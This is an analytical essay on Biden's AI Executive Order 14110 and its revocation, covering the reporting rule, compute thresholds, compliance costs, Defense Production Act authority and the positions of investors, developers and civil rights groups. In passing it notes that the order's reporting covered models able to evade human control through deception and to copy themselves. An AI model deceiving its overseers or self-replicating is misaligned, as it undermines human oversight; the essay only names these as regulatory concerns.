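# Was revoking Biden's AI Executive Order 14110 the right call?

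## What the order required and how it was revoked

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. It required developers of very large AI models to report to the federal government, and it gave federal agencies many tasks in areas including safety testing, civil rights and hiring. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office, after it had been in force for 448 days.

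How much the revocation mattered depends on the part of the order. Most of the argument was about the duty on developers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls it the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. But the core of that duty takes up less than one of the order's 36 printed pages. Nearly everything else was an instruction from the President to his own officials. The government-technology news site MeriTalk counted almost 150 actions for 50 federal bodies.

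### Executive orders and statutes

An executive order is a written instruction from the President, usually to government officials. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, explains that an order's legal force comes either from a power the Constitution gives the President or from one Congress has delegated to him by statute. An order without either basis has no legal effect. A valid order has the force of law and does not lapse when the President who signed it leaves office.

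A new President can revoke an old executive order by signing another one, for any reason, without delay and without consulting Congress. Congress can change a statute only by passing another, which requires majorities in both houses and the President's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example of the resulting reversals. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed the policy again in 2009.

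Congress can stop this back-and-forth by writing an order's terms into a statute, as it did with several orders imposing sanctions on Russia. It never did so for the Biden order, so a president could revoke it at any time by signing another order.

The order relied on a statute for one requirement, that private companies give the government information. A President can tell the Secretary of Commerce to write a report without special permission, but he needs authority from Congress to compel companies to disclose information. Biden cited the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defence, but critics disputed that it gave him this authority.

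### The reporting rule

The order's reporting requirements are in section 4.2 of *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". Anyone, including an individual, who acquired, built or possessed a large enough computing cluster also had to report.

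The order defined a dual-use foundation model mostly by what it could do. The definition covered general-purpose models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Such tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against these uses could still meet the definition. The model also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

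As a trigger for a reporting duty, most of this is awkward. Nobody can be sure whether a model makes a bioweapon easier to build until somebody has trained the model and tested it, and the government wanted to hear about training runs beforehand. So the order told Commerce to define technical conditions that a company could check in advance, and supplied stopgap numbers until it did:

- Any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, an operation being a single step of arithmetic.
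- Any model that took more than 10^23 operations, if its training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA.
- Any cluster of machines in a single data centre with internal links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason, but presumably its drafters thought that a much smaller model could be dangerous if it specialised in biology. A cluster running at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take about eleven and a half days to reach the general model threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, so around a month is more realistic.

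Whether a given model crossed the line is a matter of multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. (The six is roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, and four more to work out how the parameters should change.) Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and that much data:

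6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is a little over a third of the threshold, so its developer would have had no duty to report it. Now take a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

This model exceeds the training-compute threshold by a fifth. The rule would have exempted some very large models and covered the next size up. It also counted only the computation used in training, although Caputo points out that developers were already getting better results by having models do more computation while answering.

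A developer above the threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from intruders. It had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run) and how they were secured. It also had to report the results of its red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail or cause harm, and what it had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Cluster owners had to report only that the cluster existed, where it was, and how much computing power it had.

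The order did not require developers to get a licence to train or release a model. Officials would have learned that a powerful model was coming, but section 4.2 did not empower the Secretary of Commerce to delay or block its release, however alarming the test results. They would have needed another law to do that. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, companies also never had to run specific evaluations or report the emergence of particular capabilities. The interim wording covered only testing that a company "has conducted", so a developer that had never checked whether its model could copy itself had nothing to report about that ability.

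The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computing power to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. It directed officials to work towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory, in whole or in part, for operators of critical infrastructure.

### The rest of the order

The remaining sections dealt mainly with the government's own work. NIST had 270 days to produce guidance on generative AI and red-teaming, and the Department of Energy was to build tools for testing whether models could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Attorney General was to coordinate enforcement of existing discrimination law where AI was involved, and to report on AI in sentencing, bail and policing. Other departments were to address its use in tenant screening and public benefits. The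 Labor Department was to publish principles for employers, and White House economists were to study AI's effect on jobs. Each large agency had to appoint a chief AI officer and apply minimum safeguards when its use of AI affected people's rights or safety, but the order also discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright. It called for a hiring drive for AI specialists and quicker visas for foreign ones. Independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission fell outside the order's definition of an agency, so Biden could only encourage them to act.

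### What agencies had finished by January 2025

Most of these tasks had deadlines of a year or less, and the White House published its progress. On 29 January 2024 it listed nearly 30 completed actions, including everything due within 90 days, as MeriTalk reported. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) reported the 180-day tasks complete on 29 April, and its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) did the same for the 270-day tasks on 26 July. By the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) put the total at more than one hundred, all on schedule. These are the administration's own counts, and they are better evidence that the tasks were finished on time than that they were done well.

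Some of the work was substantial. Developers had told the Commerce Department about red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters. The White House science office had finished a framework encouraging companies that make custom DNA to screen sequences and customers. Biden had signed a National Security Memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. The budget office had issued binding memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The new AI Safety Institute had signed testing agreements with two developers, and agencies had hired more than 250 AI practitioners. Axios' *AI executive order hits 1-year mark* (2024) listed tasks with one-year deadlines, including the Attorney General's criminal justice report, guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring, and a health department programme to record clinical errors that AI causes.

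Other work was unfinished. Commerce had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the developers' reports quarterly, but had not finalized it. Starting in 2025, federally funded researchers were to be required to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the screening framework. Under the order's timetable, guidance on labelling the government's own digital content was due by about June 2025, after a series of earlier deadlines.

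By the time Trump took office, many of the order's instructions had already been carried out. Revoking an instruction to write a report within 270 days has no effect once the agency has delivered the report. The revocation could affect only the parts that were meant to continue: developers' reports, yearly assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, periodic updates to guidance, and the White House council that coordinated the work.

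### The revocation

Trump revoked the Biden order through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", which he signed on 20 January 2025. It consists of a short preamble and a list of rescissions (Federal Register, 2025), 78 in total (Crowell & Moring, *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums*). The AI order is item (ggg) of section 2, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The complaints in the preamble are about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism". EO 14148 mentions AI only in the title of the Biden order and gives no reason specific to AI for revoking it.

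Trump gave a reason three days later, in Executive Order 14179. The Biden order had already been revoked, but many accounts credit this second order with the revocation, and its wording encourages the mistake. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, states in its opening section that "this order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives" that act as barriers to innovation. But section 5 refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". EO 14179 dealt with the actions agencies had taken under the Biden order. Trump's science, AI and national security advisers were to review them all and identify any that might stand in the way of American "global AI dominance". Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Where they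 could not do so immediately, they were to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed. The order also called for an AI Action Plan and for revisions to the budget office's memos.

EO 14148 had also ordered a review of actions taken under all the orders it listed, and a separate review of every Biden-era National Security Memorandum. The actions had to be reviewed because revoking an order does not undo everything done under it. An agency's rule or guidance document is a separate legal act, usually based on powers that Congress gave the agency directly, and it stays in place until the agency withdraws it. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) explains that the difficulty of doing so depends on how far the work has progressed. To repeal a final regulation, an agency generally has to publish a proposal, take and consider public comments, issue a new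 final rule, and normally wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. It can withdraw guidance without that procedure, and a new administration can halt an unfinished regulation immediately.

Removing the health department's finished rule on transparency for algorithms in medical record software would have taken a full rulemaking, while the Labor Department could have withdrawn its advice to employers simply by deciding to. Crowell & Moring warned clients that agencies have sometimes taken months or years to carry out such changes. Two days after the revocation, the law firm Wiley Rein wrote in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that the fate of many of the order's projects was uncertain. It also noted that Trump's list of revoked orders did not include two other Biden orders touching on AI, one on data centres and one on cybersecurity. Later in 2025, Caputo found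 that many of the rules the order had called for were still in place while agencies worked to rescind them.

The reporting requirement had no such protection. It was already in effect, but it depended on the President's instruction in section 4.2. The regulation that might have made it last longer was only a proposal, which the new administration could drop on its first day.

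## The case for revoking the order

### The administration's reasons

Soon after Biden signed the order, Trump began signalling on the campaign trail that he would revoke it (Fortune, 2024). In July 2024 the Republican Party (2024) put the pledge in its platform, calling the order a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". The party said it would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

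The administration kept to these themes in office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), a fact sheet issued with EO 14179, accused Biden of "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and said his requirements would stifle private innovation and threaten American technological leadership. In a December 2025 order against state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump recalled revoking "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

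The White House complained that Biden's order burdened companies, pushed political bias into AI, and put America's lead over China at risk, but it gave little detail on any of these points. Neither the fact sheet nor the two Trump orders names a provision that did harm, a company that Biden's order held back, or a cost in money or time.

The complaint about bias mostly concerns the order's civil rights sections. EO 14179 calls for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register), language that Fortune (2025) linked to Elon Musk, then a Trump adviser, who had warned of "woke AI". Trump gave his clearest example in his December 2025 order, which argued that a Colorado ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false results to avoid treating protected groups differently. Someone who shares that worry could reasonably object to the Biden order's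 guidance on discrimination in hiring, housing and benefits. This is a disagreement about values, and a new President is entitled to act on it. It gave Trump a reason to withdraw the civil rights instructions, but not to stop collecting test results on biological weapons, because the reporting rule did not tell developers how their models should answer anything.

The complaint about China starts from the fact that American companies had to report under the order and Chinese companies did not. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked the order, and the investors who had opposed the order soon cited the model. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, warned that failing to put competitiveness first could let other countries catch up. But the order can only have made the United States lose ground if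 it slowed American developers, so the complaint about China depends on the complaint that the order was burdensome.

### The investors' argument

Venture capitalists made a more detailed case, especially those at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley investment firm. Within days of Biden signing the order, the firm sent him a letter objecting to it. The heads of the software company Replit, the French AI developer Mistral and the e-commerce company Shopify also signed the letter, according to the Press Herald. Andreessen Horowitz partner Martin Casado said a reporting requirement would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, warned governments against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy".

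In February 2024 Ben Horowitz, one of the firm's founders, told Axios (2024) that parts of the order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". In regulatory capture, an industry's established companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) argue in *The Little Tech Agenda* that this happens when a startup grows until it dominates its market, then lobbies for rules that it can afford and new rivals cannot. They do not mention the Biden order by name, but claim that the government was allowing agencies to "hobble" AI as they had cryptocurrency.

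*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, published it a week after the revocation and aimed it mainly at state legislatures. He points out that no single law governs how computers are built, but someone who commits fraud with a computer is still guilty of fraud. Likewise, the United States let people build freely on the internet's basic protocols and held them responsible for what they did there. A rule triggered by the amount of computation used in training regulates development. A large company may be able to assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, but a startup cannot. He thinks the public gains little from such rules, because fraud and civil rights violations are already illegal whether or not the culprit used AI.

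The history is selective, because American law does regulate how companies make some dangerous products, including medicines and aircraft, where punishing someone after a disaster is a poor substitute for preventing it. So a good deal depends on whether the most capable models are more like personal computers or aircraft. Punishment afterwards makes some sense for Perault's examples of harm, which are fraud, civil rights violations and intimate images shared without consent, but much less for the weapons and large-scale hacking that Section 4.2 was mostly concerned with.

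The criticism of compute thresholds is stronger. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected that some models trained with enormous computation might pose little threat, while a smaller and better model might pose far more. ITIF wanted thresholds based on performance, which would track danger more closely but could not give the government notice before a training run, as compute thresholds were meant to do. The need for a better threshold is also a reason to amend the rule, but not obviously a reason to scrap it. Horowitz objected instead that the threshold was too difficult to enforce.

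The investors worried most about the order's effect on open models. Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. ITIF noted that questions about who owns and possesses a model are hard to apply to such projects. The order did not limit the publication of weights, but it directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within Commerce, to study the risks and benefits and recommend what to do. Critics saw the study as a first step towards restrictions that would shut out startups and academics. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani were more hopeful. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, they called the order "good news on paper" but said much depended on the details. In July 2024 the NTIA advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them for the time being. So six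 months before the revocation, the process Biden set up had produced roughly the answer a16z wanted on open models.

Fears for open models persisted after the order was revoked. Fortune (2026) reported on a July 2026 letter defending them, signed by about 25 parties including a16z, Microsoft, Meta and IBM. By then, investors had a good deal of influence in the administration the signers were addressing. Trump had made the venture capitalist David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, one of three officials whom EO 14179 put in charge of reviewing what agencies had done under the Biden order.

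### What the reporting rule would have cost

The Commerce Department's proposed regulation of 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) is the best available check on the claim that the order was burdensome, because the department had to estimate how many companies the regulation would cover and how much work it would cause.

Every quarter, a company would email Commerce to say whether it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the size threshold, or planned to do either within six months. If so, Commerce would send questions about training plans, security, ownership of the weights and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fill any gaps in its answers and seven days to clarify anything unclear. A company with nothing more to report would confirm that each quarter for seven quarters and could then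 stop reporting.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that the work would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about two and a half full-time employees for the whole industry, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15. If outside lawyers did all of it at $500 an hour, the bill would be $2.5 million a year, or about $170,000 for each of 15 companies.

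Compare that with the price of the training run that triggers the duty. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2024, manages very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in practice, and cost something like $2 an hour to rent:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours ≈ $140 million

On these rough assumptions, the paperwork adds about a tenth of one percent to the cost of a single training run. The rule as it stood also posed little risk to small companies. Under the size standards that Commerce applied, a small business has revenue of at most $47 million a year, and the limit is lower in some industries. A single run at the threshold would cost about three times that. A startup with hundreds of millions of dollars from investors could reach the threshold, but it could also pay for 333 hours of paperwork.

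Commerce's estimate of 5,000 hours deserves some suspicion, because the department produced it to support its own proposal and did not show how it arrived at the figure. Commerce could also ask about matters beyond the listed topics, which already included a catch-all for other information about safety, reliability or national security risks. The estimate also leaves out companies' worry that their secrets might leak, although Commerce promised to keep the answers confidential, as the Defense Production Act requires. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, the cost would still be around one percent of that of a large training run, which makes it very hard to argue that the industry was in danger of paralysis.

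Opponents had a better argument that the order could come to cover more companies over time. It told the Secretary of Commerce to keep updating the technical conditions, so a later Secretary could have lowered the threshold without asking Congress. Computation also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers smaller companies as time passes. Commerce expected the number of covered companies to grow, though it said updates to the thresholds might limit this. The one threshold change it proposed favoured the companies, raising the internal link speed a computing cluster had to exceed to count from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

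From 20 January 2025, however, the Secretary with the power to lower the threshold would have been Trump's own, and could have left it alone or raised it. The danger the critics described would have come from a later administration. That administration could issue a new order with a lower threshold whether or not Trump had revoked this one, though the precedent of leaving it in place might have made that a little easier.

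Commerce had not finalized the regulation when the order was revoked. Developers had instead reported through a mandatory survey that it sent them on 26 January 2024, so for most of the order's life the burden was smaller than even these estimates suggest. Critics still describe a large effect. The summary of *The State of American AI Policy*, an a16z podcast (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), refers to "executive orders that chilled innovation". That effect is difficult to rule out entirely because there is no record of the models that companies decided not to train.

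### What the largest developers said

The companies most likely to fall under the reporting rule were much quieter about it than the investors. When the order came out, Google and Anthropic did not comment for the story the Press Herald carried. Microsoft pointed to congressional testimony in which its president, Brad Smith, had supported licensing of AI by an independent government body, a step well beyond anything in the order. OpenAI pointed to a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who favoured regulating established companies with powerful models but warned against damaging competition. That same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind backed a statement from a British summit that governments should have a role in testing models.

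Microsoft's public position then changed. Four days before the 2024 election, Microsoft and a16z published a joint position, *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024). They wanted regulation to focus on how people apply and misuse AI, to protect open-source development, and to be adopted only where its benefits exceed its costs. They did not mention the Biden order.

After the revocation, the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan and received 8,755 comments by the March 2025 deadline, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and share what they learned about risks. In exchange, they would get relief from state laws. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year, and argued that such laws could help China because they are easier to enforce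 against American companies than Chinese ones. Google also asked for federal law to replace differing state rules on frontier models, according to Just Security's survey of the responses.

Anthropic (2025), by contrast, urged the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build up the government's ability to test models. It wrote that developers "should be required" to test their systems if evidence emerged of critical national security risks. Anthropic welcomed much of the July 2025 Action Plan but still wanted standards requiring developers to be more open about their work.

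The companies did not ask for repeal in these statements, but that is weaker evidence than it may seem. The order had already been revoked by March 2025, and a company hoping for favours from a new administration had little to gain by praising Biden's policy. The companies may also have said other things in private. Still, the loudest public demands came from investors and smaller companies, while the developers who had to spend time on the rule seem to have found it tolerable. By 2025 OpenAI and Google were more worried about the states. Meta, which published the weights of its main models, had the most at stake in the argument over openness, and it later signed the July 2026 letter.

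A rule protects large companies from competitors only if it is an obstacle to those competitors, and the order required nothing of a challenger until it was ready to spend more than $100 million on a training run. This weakens a reply Horowitz could make, that large companies would of course accept a rule that protects them. The capture argument is much stronger against licensing, which Smith and Altman had both supported in 2023 and which the order did not include.

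### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

The rule also faced a legal objection that did not depend on its cost to companies. Biden relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act for authority to demand the reports.

The section lets the President demand reports and records from any person, inspect premises and take sworn testimony where "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. Congress specified that this includes collecting information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly, covering homeland security, space and "any directly related activity" as well as military production. An earlier order had delegated the President's power to the Commerce Department, which has long used it to send compulsory surveys to industries that matter to the military.

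Critics, including Republican legislators and state attorneys general, thought Biden had stretched section 705 of the Defense Production Act too far. The section's power to ask questions exists to serve the rest of the Act, which is about getting industry to produce what the country needs for its defence. Asking how many companies can train a large model clearly relates to that purpose, but asking whether a chatbot makes it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon is about protecting the public from a product. If section 705 covers the second question, a President could demand regular safety reports from almost any industry that sells something to the armed forces, and Congress would have unknowingly granted a general power to supervise private technology in 1950. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, made the broader constitutional complaint in *GOP platform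 distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree".

Commerce gave its answer in the September 2024 proposal. It said that makers of aircraft, tanks, signals equipment and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products and would want to use the most capable models. The government therefore needed to know who was developing such models and whether enough of them would be available. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable, because an unpredictable model in a weapon could kill people, and whether they were secure, because an enemy might sabotage them. Finally, it wanted to know how the models performed in tests on biological weapons, hacking and self-replication, so that it could prepare the defence industry for enemies who used the models themselves.

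The early steps of the argument are convincing. Reports on training plans, computing clusters and security look much like the industrial surveys that Commerce already ran. The last step is weaker, because tests for biological weapons are only indirectly linked to the capacity of the defence industry, and the order presented those tests as a matter of public safety. Biden's lawyers could have relied on the breadth of "homeland security" and on the discretion that the section gives the President. But judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes after the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in June 2024, so Commerce would have had to persuade them that its reading was the best one. A court might well have upheld the requirement to report clusters and training runs but struck out some of the questions about dangerous capabilities.

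No court appears to have ruled on the legal objection before the revocation made it moot. The Trump administration did not rely on the objection, since neither the fact sheet nor EO 14179 mentions the Defense Production Act. The objection applies only to the reporting rule, not to Biden's instructions to his own officials.

The Act also put a time limit on the rule. When Trump took office, Section 705 was due to expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed it. Had he kept the order, he would have needed Congress to extend the section within about eight months to keep requiring the reports. A president reviving the rule on the same basis in 2026 would also need Congress to keep the section in force.

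## The case for keeping the order

Many critics of the revocation complained that Trump had removed Biden's AI policy before he had one of his own. AI safety groups mainly regretted losing the reports the order required from AI developers, while civil rights groups regretted losing safeguards for people subject to algorithmic decisions. Former Biden officials defended the whole order as a light and useful start, though some of the order's defenders wanted a statute instead.

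### The loss of compulsory reports

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, responded on the day of the revocation. In *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*, MacKenzie wrote that the revocation ended the requirement for frontier developers to share safety test results with the government, and that Trump had offered no immediate replacement. But ARI's director, Eric Gastfriend, said Trump still had "a strong foundation" for AI policy, going back to his first term. Three days later, in ARI's *Trump Issues AI Executive Order*, Gastfriend called EO 14179 a "placeholder" and said agencies had already frozen work on the AI policies they had begun under Biden.

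The order's reporting rule was the government's only way to require AI developers to share safety information. Most of the leading companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to share such information with governments voluntarily, and TIME reported during the election campaign that a repeal might therefore have no immediate effect on national security. But a company can leave a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, or choose which results to hand over, and a company that never joined has no obligation to share anything. Officials may most need information from the developers who are least willing to volunteer it.

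Some critics overstated what the rule required. The order had covered only the tests that developers chose to run, but Accountable Tech (2025), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said developers would "no longer be required to test or report" the security threats their models pose. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told TIME in 2024 that scrapping the order would "feel like going back to ground zero". That is nearly true of compulsory reporting but too strong for the order as a whole, since agencies kept the staff they had hired and the guidance they had written.

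Reports could have helped officials respond to a dangerous model, even though officials could not have delayed its release. If a developer had told the Commerce Department that its next model could break into banking software, officials could have warned the banks, checked the government's own systems, asked the company to wait, or gone to Congress for more power. Any of these steps would have depended on officials who understood the report and were willing to act on it. Outside researchers could not have caught what officials missed, because the reports were confidential.

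So the rule offered little beyond early warning, and the case for keeping it rests on the low cost of providing that warning. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) argued that there was "no evidence" that basic transparency and reporting had held AI back, which is consistent with Commerce's estimate of small costs. There is also no well-known example of a report under the rule preventing a harm, though confidentiality may explain some of that, and the rule was in effect for only about a year.

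Defenders of the rule can also answer Horowitz's complaint about attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D" (a FLOP is one of the operations that the threshold counted). They can say that the threshold only decided which companies would receive questions. If a harmless model crossed it, the developer lost some hours to paperwork. A dangerous model that falls below the threshold is a much more serious problem, because the government gets no report on it.

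DeepSeek's R1 shows how easily that could happen. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, one of the best reasoning models of the time. DeepSeek built it from an earlier model, V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them to process each token. V3's training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, and counting only the parameters in use:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

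Training DeepSeek's V3 model took about a thirtieth of the computing power that triggered the order's reporting requirement, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1 added comparatively little. An American company that trained an identical model would not have had to report it.

Commerce could have lowered the threshold to catch such models. But at the rough prices used earlier for a run of 10^26 operations, training one would cost about $5 million, which many startups can afford. A threshold low enough to cover R1 would also have covered the small companies that the investors said they were defending. As developers learned to train good models with less computation, it became harder to keep the rule both light and comprehensive.

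### People judged by algorithms

Civil rights groups were more concerned with AI already in use. In December 2025 Maya Wiley, head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, said in the Lawyers' Committee's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order* that automated systems had "wrongly blocked countless individuals from housing, health care, and jobs". Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at AI Accountability Laws* (2025) adds that AI systems had led to the wrong person being imprisoned and to mistaken firings. Both groups were responding to Trump's order against state AI laws, but they also objected that he had left people without federal safeguards.

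In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The algorithm cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse who assessed her could not explain the result. Legal aid lawyers who sued the state later discovered that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly.

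Biden's order addressed this kind of problem by telling the health department to publish a plan for how states and cities should use such systems in the benefit programmes it oversees. The plan had to encourage states and cities to tell recipients about the software, check regularly for unjust denials, and let people appeal to a human. The budget office's memos set binding safeguards for the federal government's own systems.

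People lost less on 20 January 2025 than Accountable Tech claimed. It said the order had protected families from discrimination in housing and criminal justice, and patients from unsafe medical tools, and that "these protections disappear". But the order mostly promised protection through agency documents, which the revocation did not cancel, and the discrimination statutes did not change. Advice to a state on how to run an algorithm is also weaker than a right that someone like Dobbs could enforce in court. The immediate loss was the President's instruction to continue this work. The White House said its planned revision of the budget office's memos would remove "harmful barriers" to American leadership.

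The administration replied that rules of this kind built ideology into AI. In July 2025 Trump told agencies to buy only AI models that were "free from top-down ideological bias". Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, who directs the Leadership Conference's centre on technology, answered that there was "no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works (The Leadership Conference, 2025). Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, accused Republicans of a double standard. In letters to six AI companies, he pointed to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company (Senator Edward Markey's office, 2025).

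The two sides were partly arguing about different things. People can agree that a disabled woman should be able to find out why her care was cut and have a person check the decision, whatever their views on social justice. Biden's plan for benefits also called for analysis of whether the algorithms produced equitable outcomes, and people disagree about what "equitable" means. Someone might fear that officials would adjust a program's results until every group came out equal. That fear is a reason to revise the instructions about outcomes but not to drop notice, testing or appeals, yet EO 14148 revoked the whole order without distinguishing between them.

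### Former officials and Democrats in Congress

Alondra Nelson ran the White House science office for part of Biden's term but left before he signed the order. On the day of the revocation, in the Center for American Progress' *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, she called the repeal "payback to Silicon Valley billionaires" and asked whether it had been "too much to ask AI developers for transparency" about safety testing.

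Nelson also made an economic argument. Americans mistrust AI more than people in most developed countries do, she told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and businesses need them to trust it before they will adopt it. On this view, safeguards help the industry grow. The argument is plausible for the rules on medical software or government services, which people encounter directly. It is less convincing for the reporting rule, because confidential answers to the Commerce Department are unlikely to reassure the public.

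What companies did while the order was in force is better evidence that it was compatible with growth. Within days of returning to office, Trump announced a joint venture between OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build data centres, with an initial investment of $100 billion, according to the Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*. The companies must have done most of the planning under Biden's order. They knew by then that Trump intended to revoke it, so the deal doesn't show that they would have accepted the order indefinitely. Still, an industry close to paralysis would have been unlikely to plan an investment of that size.

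The order also had much in common with Trump's earlier policy. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* that "a lot of the broad strokes" resembled Trump's first-term orders. Those orders had also asked agencies to use AI that was safe, trustworthy and respectful of privacy and individual rights.

Defenders often added that agencies had already carried out most of the order. ARI said so, as did the Conference Board, a business research group. This makes it harder to believe that the order was about to burden anyone severely, but it also means that revoking it did less damage. The law firm Mintz (2025) called the revocation "to some degree a symbolic first move" by which Trump set himself apart from Biden. The loss could still be serious if the unfinished part was the most important. Safety groups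 thought it was, because it included the developers' reports.

In March 2025, Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, told the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* that the administration had been "building a foundation" for something that would not arrive during its time in office. He said the next team would have to deal with it. Buchanan was defending the order as preparation, so its lack of any power to stop a dangerous model weakens his defense less than it might seem to. But preparation is useful only if a successor chooses to build on it, and Biden had used an executive order, which his successor could cancel with a signature.

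Some of the order's supporters had foreseen this. Ami Fields-Meyer, who worked on it in the White House, told TIME six months before the revocation that a federal statute "would bring a lot more stability to AI policy". More than 80 AI bills were then before Congress, but none was likely to pass soon, according to TIME. After the revocation, Accountable Tech also urged Congress to legislate.

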